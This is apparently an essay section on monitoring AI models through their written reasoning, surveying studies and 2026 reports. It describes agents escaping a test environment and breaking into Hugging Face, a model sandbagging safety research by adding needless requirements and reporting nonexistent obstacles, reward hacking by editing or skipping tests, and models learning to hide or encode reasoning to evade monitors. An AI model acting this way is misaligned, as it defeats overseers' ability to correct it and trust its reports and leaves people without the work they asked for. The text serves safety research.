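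### Reports from October and November 2026

OpenAI's monitoring now extends well beyond the filter that Lanham described. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, published on 30 October, describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity. Other models then read the monitored model's reasoning and check its tool use, and a further set can investigate the full record and decide whether to call in a person.

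OpenAI replayed the record of a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is promising, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the replay. In September, the system flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but by then the model was already online. Lanham's filter would have had to stop the model before it acted. Business Today also doesn't report how much the written reasoning contributed, compared with the probes and the record of actions.

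In November, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi concludes that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they also see the model's actions. His conclusion is a forecast, and the adversarial tests alone don't show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use.

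Another OpenAI report that month did concern ordinary use. thezvi explains in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra was adding unnecessary requirements to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors didn't flag it.

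The researchers then gave Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the difference was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly.

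If he is right, Astra wasn't carrying out a long-term plan against safety research. But it was still hiding its reluctance from the people it worked for, and some of the reasoning contained only a brief ethical doubt. A filter can't block a decision that the model hasn't written down, so preventing this failure depends on Lanham's first two tasks.

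## What training pressure does to the reasoning text

A filter blocks a bad plan but doesn't change the model that wrote it. If an overseer stops the budget model from cancelling the audit tonight, the model will probably try again the next time an audit comes up. Lanham thought ordinary training might often produce models that reason in ways their developers reject. She suggested having people rate the reasoning itself and using RLHF to train the model to reason in ways they approve of.

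In the same paragraph, she warned that this remedy might amount to optimizing against the technique that lets developers see what the model is doing, which could push the model to obscure its reasoning. Anyone who tried it would have to watch closely for hidden messages.

A commenter on her post raised a different worry, that training could make the reasoning text less readable even if it rewarded only the answer. Either problem would leave an overseer unable to use the text, but they have different causes, and a fix for unreadable text can make it less honest.

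### Rewarding correct answers

The commenter predicted that training a model on whether its conclusions are correct would make its reasoning drift away from human language, for two reasons. The training would favor packing more information into each token than people do. It might also favor expressing things people don't normally say, such as the many fuzzy correlations that models learn. For example, the budget model might have learned from thousands of past jobs that a certain mix of cost, hour and department usually means waste. English has no word for that mix, so the model might start using an unrelated word for it.

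A reward for correct answers is indifferent to wording. "The audit costs $450, which covers the overspend" and "aud 450 ok" earn the same if they lead to the same command. The pressure the commenter described therefore appears only where denser text helps the model get more answers right, or where developers limit or penalize the length of the reasoning. (Gwern's argument about raters who prefer short answers is a case of this.)

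Training pressure can also keep the reasoning in human language. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025) that a language model first learns from human text. The reasoning that helps it most is therefore likely to be in human language already, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps.

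Developers can try to keep the reasoning text close to human writing with a KL penalty. The commenter expected this to preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. The penalty depends on how likely a reference model would be to write the same words, not on whether the answer depended on them. Suppose the budget model silently decides to cancel the audit and then writes three bland sentences about costs. A reference model would be likely to write similar sentences, so the penalty would be small. Even a penalty strong enough to keep the text readable would not tell the overseer whether it was authentic.

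### How far the language has drifted

DeepSeek published the clearest early example in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding mainly correct answers, without first giving it examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered the model's scores.

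The commenter was right that this could happen, though R1-Zero's mixing of languages doesn't prove that it was fitting more information into its reasoning. DeepSeek's fix matters as much as the problem, because it made the text readable by rewarding the text itself. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's rewards for coherent reasoning as a sign that developers have begun to train on reasoning steps as well as results.

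OpenAI's models showed a milder change. The transcripts that Baker and colleagues published read like hurried notes, with small words left out. The model wrote "Hard to implement entire reader" about one programming task. A reader can easily supply missing words like "the", and another language model, GPT-4o, understood the notes well enough to catch nearly all of two common kinds of cheating. But a reader on LessWrong saw the missing words as a possible first step towards a hidden code, and suggested having a second model rephrase each sentence and blank out any that made no sense.

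In the rewording test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changing the wording made almost no difference. This also counts against the commenter's mechanism, at least for mathematics.

OpenAI has since tracked how monitorability changes during reinforcement learning, and its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that this training doesn't appear to cause meaningful damage at the scale of current leading models. The results came from training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1, and this finding is an average over many tasks. A LessWrong discussion of the results pointed out that on some tasks, where the models could manage with less reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. More capable models can manage with less reasoning on more tasks, so these exceptions may be a better guide than the average to how monitorable future models will be.

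In November 2026, OpenAI became more pessimistic about monitoring models through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase control, although OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced it. The company calls both measures imperfect but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up.

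The text can stay in plain English while the model does less of its reasoning there and has more choice about what to write. This differs somewhat from the future the commenter described. GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern better than that of a model with a private language, since most of its decline in monitorability came from shorter reasoning.

### Rewarding approved reasoning

The second worry appeared in print about two months before Lanham's post. Yudkowsky (2022) raised it in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster posted on 5 June. Item 27 considers a developer who trains a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts". The training pushes the model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the edited version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

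Yudkowsky didn't estimate how much of the training pressure goes in each direction, and the value of Lanham's remedy depends on that split. A simple example shows what determines it. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for writing a program that passes some tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time, while cheating, for instance by editing the tests, always passes.

The developer can add one of two penalties. The first deducts 1 whenever an overseer reads about cheating in the model's reasoning. The second deducts 1 whenever a check on the finished program finds cheating. This check finds cheating half the time, and no one looks at the reasoning.

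| Behaviour | Average reward, no penalty | With a penalty on the reasoning | With a penalty on cheating found in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and stays silent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalty on the reasoning separates open cheating from honest work, but not silent cheating, because neither silent cheating nor honest work leaves anything in the text to flag. Only the test results distinguish those two, and silent cheating scores higher. The check on the program is much cruder and misses half the cheating, but it treats open and silent cheating alike. Hiding the cheating therefore brings no extra reward, and honest work earns the most.

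A penalty on the reasoning can still look like a success at first. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the model cheats openly 300 times, cheats silently 5 times and works honestly 695 times, and that each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to its average reward. After one round under the first penalty, total cheating has fallen from 30.5% to 1.2% of attempts, all of it silent, and a developer might well stop worrying. But silent cheating earns an average reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.6, so silent cheating's share keeps growing, to 8.5% after five rounds and 54% after ten.

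Real training is messier than this, and the result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that cheating earns more reward than honest work. If both earned the same, silent cheating would stay below 1%. The second is that the model can cheat without writing about it. If it can't, the second row of the table is unavailable, at least until the model finds another way to write the same thing.

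### What the overseer caught at OpenAI

Baker and colleagues tested both halves of Lanham's third task, the filter and the training, on programming work. They were looking for *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing the intended work. People do this too. In 1902 the government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for each tail handed in, and some people started farming rats.

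In the first part, they watched a reasoning model while OpenAI was still training it. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was the company's most advanced at the time. It had to add a feature to a codebase so that a set of automated tests would pass. During the training run, it discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that caused the tests to be skipped.

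The overseer was GPT-4o, a weaker programmer than the model it monitored, with instructions to look for signs of cheating. One version saw only the model's actions and final output, and the other also saw its reasoning. The researchers could find every use of the two tricks with a simple text search, so they knew what share each version had caught.

| What the overseer saw | Ending the program early | Skipping the tests | Both tricks together |
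|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning, actions and output | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. The share of alarms that were correct fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. Both of these last figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted an alarm about any other kind of cheating as false.

The model also cheated in many other ways. It wrote empty functions where the tests checked little. It found a compiled copy of the official solution left in the files and decompiled it. In one case, it replaced a software library with a fake version, along with 19 other files. Some of these cheats would have taken a person a long time to find from the code, but the model often stated them in its reasoning.

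The result strongly supports Lanham's expectation that an overseer would learn more from reasoning than from outputs, and that a simpler model could serve as the overseer. But the researchers acknowledge that they know the detection rate only for two tricks that were easy to search for. They had found few hacks that the overseer missed, but they hadn't looked systematically, and cheating that left no trace in the reasoning would have been the hardest to notice.

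### Training against the overseer

In the second part, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in the same kind of environment and made cheating easy by letting it edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests with the model's edits but failed at least one after they reversed those edits. They could therefore identify cheating without relying on the model's written reasoning.

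When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated steadily more often and wrote about it openly in its reasoning. By halfway through training, an overseer that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

They then changed the reward so that the model also had to avoid being flagged by this overseer. The new model produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the overseer caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical transcript, the model considers a few ways to fix the program, plans to double-check some functions, and then rewrites a test so that it passes whatever the program does.

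This is the pattern item 27 describes, and in this case some of the training pressure did improve the model's behaviour. But the developer can no longer tell how much. The researchers could see the remaining cheating in this experiment because they had built a task with a known loophole. On a real task without a known loophole to check, the reasoning would look clean, the scores would be higher, and nobody could tell that the model was misaligned.

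Baker and colleagues note that such simple cheating succeeded only because the overseer never looked at the actions. An overseer that saw the model rewrite a test could have flagged it. It might also be difficult for a model to replace an entire library without writing about it first, though they expect this to become easier as models get better at working without written steps.

They also compared the two models using the overseer as a filter. Each model tried each task up to 32 times, and they took the first solution whose reasoning the overseer accepted. Early in training, the model that had learned to satisfy the overseer solved more tasks honestly than the candid model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the candid model's rate stayed low.

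Lanham had proposed both uses of the overseer, but here one undermined the other. The filter works as long as the model doesn't learn from it. But halfway through training, the candid model cheated so often and so openly that the filter rejected nearly everything, and often none of 32 attempts produced an acceptable solution.

Baker and colleagues note that their result complicates the usual argument for process supervision, which Ought had recommended as the safer way to train. Scoring a model's reasoning is a form of process supervision, but it differs from Ought's design in that one model writes the whole chain of reasoning and can leave things out.

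Innocent-looking reasoning text can make oversight worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (November 2026) reported a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's work in a security simulation. The overseer missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Baker and colleagues found the opposite. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or published the number of records. The Institute suspects that models from one family may share blind spots, and there is no evidence that training on the reasoning caused the result.

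### When the model needs the words

The model that hid its cheating from GPT-4o apparently didn't need the sentences it had dropped. Skaf and colleagues tested what happens when a model relies on the penalized text to answer correctly. They chose tasks on which a small model did much better with written reasoning. They rewarded correct answers and penalized the model whenever its reasoning contained words it would normally use to reach them. They gave it no instruction or hint to hide anything.

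The model substituted other expressions for the forbidden ones and kept solving the problems the same way. On a multiplication task, the researchers extended the list of forbidden expressions twice, eventually to about 70, and each time the model switched to one that wasn't on it.

On another task, the model had to track which side of a coin was facing up over a series of flips. To test whether it used its coded notes, the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning on 320 problems. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, when the opening included a fixed coded value, but stayed at 98% when the same opening left the value out, so the model's answers depended on the code.

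On a task involving named characters, the model learned to disguise the names that training penalized, and the habit spread to names it had never seen during that training. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model could acquire such a habit from harmless tidying of its language and later apply it to something that matters. Their experiment is a first step towards testing this, but it shows the habit spreading only between names, which is far from showing that it would spread to sabotage.

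This adds another row to the reward table, for a model that cheats and writes about it in disguised words. Such a model earns as much as one that cheats silently, and a model that needs the written reasoning can still use this strategy. However, the overseer in these experiments was only a program that searched for a list of strings, and a person could have seen through many of the substitutions. Consistent with this, Schulz and colleagues later found that models learn an obvious code almost immediately but struggle to reason inside text that looks ordinary.

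### Silence without a penalty

Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading even when the reasoning itself is not trained on. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, rewarding a model only for its answers taught it to follow hints that its reasoning rarely mentioned.

OpenAI's candid model also learned to cheat when it was rewarded only for results, but it wrote about its cheating almost every time. The most likely reason for the difference is that its cheating took more steps. Copying a hinted answer takes one step, so the model could do it silently from the start. Getting round a set of tests means finding the right files, choosing a trick and carrying it out over many actions, and a model that writes as it works has many chances to mention the plan. If this explanation is right, leaving the reasoning alone preserves the overseer's ability to detect complicated misbehaviour, but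 helps much less with simple misbehaviour such as cancelling the audit.

Some pressure also reaches the text when nobody applies it on purpose. Baker and colleagues list several routes:

- Developers train a model's answers to follow usage policies, and because the same network writes the reasoning, the effect can leak into it.
- Users choose between responses after reading a summary of the reasoning, and developers train on their choices.
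- A penalty on long reasoning can move some of the work out of the text.
- Developers repair the flaws that the overseer reveals and leave the ones it misses, so any hacks that the model doesn't write about survive and earn rewards.

The last of these applied to OpenAI's own training run, although the researchers found no sign that it caused harm. It complicates Lanham's proposal because even a developer who uses the overseer only to find problems slightly selects against the ones the overseer can find.

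### What developers do now

Baker and colleagues recommended leaving the reasoning unrestricted and keeping it for monitoring. A company that wants to show users a presentable version can have a second model summarize the reasoning. The company then doesn't need to train the first model to keep its reasoning polite or to leave out dangerous chemistry it considers before refusing a request.

For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid, all else equal, training the reasoning to "look nice" or for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. The Forum declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, since public attention would give them a motive to clean it up. It leaves room for one exception to its training advice, because future research might show that process supervision is worth having even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

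On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which offers "initial guidelines" for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, the models that score outputs during training, should not be able to see the step-by-step reasoning of the model being trained. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models in use.

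Other guidelines on the list address the behaviour itself. OpenAI wants developers to fix training tasks so that cheating isn't rewarded, and to adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. These changes apply to the last column of the reward table and leave the reasoning to a separate monitor, which can alert a person and pause the run.

The rule about graders is easy to break by accident, and OpenAI had already done so. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of how graders were exposed to the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI argued that the mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood had discussed the evidence with OpenAI staff, and its reviewer mostly agreed. The early stage of Baker and colleagues' experiment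 suggests that a small amount of exposure may be harmless, but nobody can say in advance how much exposure is harmless.

The other safeguard is to measure monitorability. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of models as far back as o3, and has released many of its tests so that other developers can report comparable figures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

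InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

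### The price of leaving the reasoning alone

A developer who follows these rules gives up the training method that Lanham proposed, which uses people's disapproval of the reasoning directly as a reward signal to teach the model to reason better. People can still act on what they read by blocking an action, stopping a training run or refusing to release a model.

On OpenAI's programming tasks, a detector that read the reasoning caught 95% of the tricks, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. If graders can't see the reasoning, training has to rely on something like the weaker detector, which is most likely to miss the tricks that are hardest to recognise from actions. The developer can still use the stronger detector to learn that something is wrong, but then has to find the flaw in the task and fix it by hand.

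A developer who never trains on the reasoning also gives up some performance. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model trained against the overseer was for a while both more honest and more capable than the one whose reasoning stayed candid. They call this loss a *monitorability tax*, which developers would bear by accepting slightly weaker models or more expensive ones. OpenAI also uses the term for the extra computing power needed to produce each answer with a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor.

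The rule also leaves no obvious remedy for the first worry. If a model's reasoning drifts into mixed languages or private shorthand, the direct fix is to reward readable text, as DeepSeek did, but that is also training on the reasoning. Rewarding a model for keeping to one language gives it much less reason to hide a plan than penalizing it for admitting one, but the experiments by Skaf and colleagues show that even a narrow penalty on words can teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

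Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that does not penalize admissions. The reward is higher when a model's reasoning is more informative about its output, as measured by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks. An observer at first has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated on a given task. If the reasoning lets the observer judge correctly 90% of the time, both when the model cheated and when it didn't, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits. It would provide the full bit if the model disclosed all its cheating, and none if the reasoning read the same whether or not the model cheated.

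The method needs no overseer during training and no examples labelled as good or bad. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after other training, which for one model was training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been made less monitorable.

This would recover part of what Lanham wanted, since developers could train for candour and then use the filter on what the model wrote. It wouldn't teach the model to have better plans. The reasoning could also be informative in this technical sense without being readable, because a consistent private code can predict an output as well as plain English does. This training also makes a reward depend on the reasoning again, which is close to what OpenAI's September guideline was meant to prevent.
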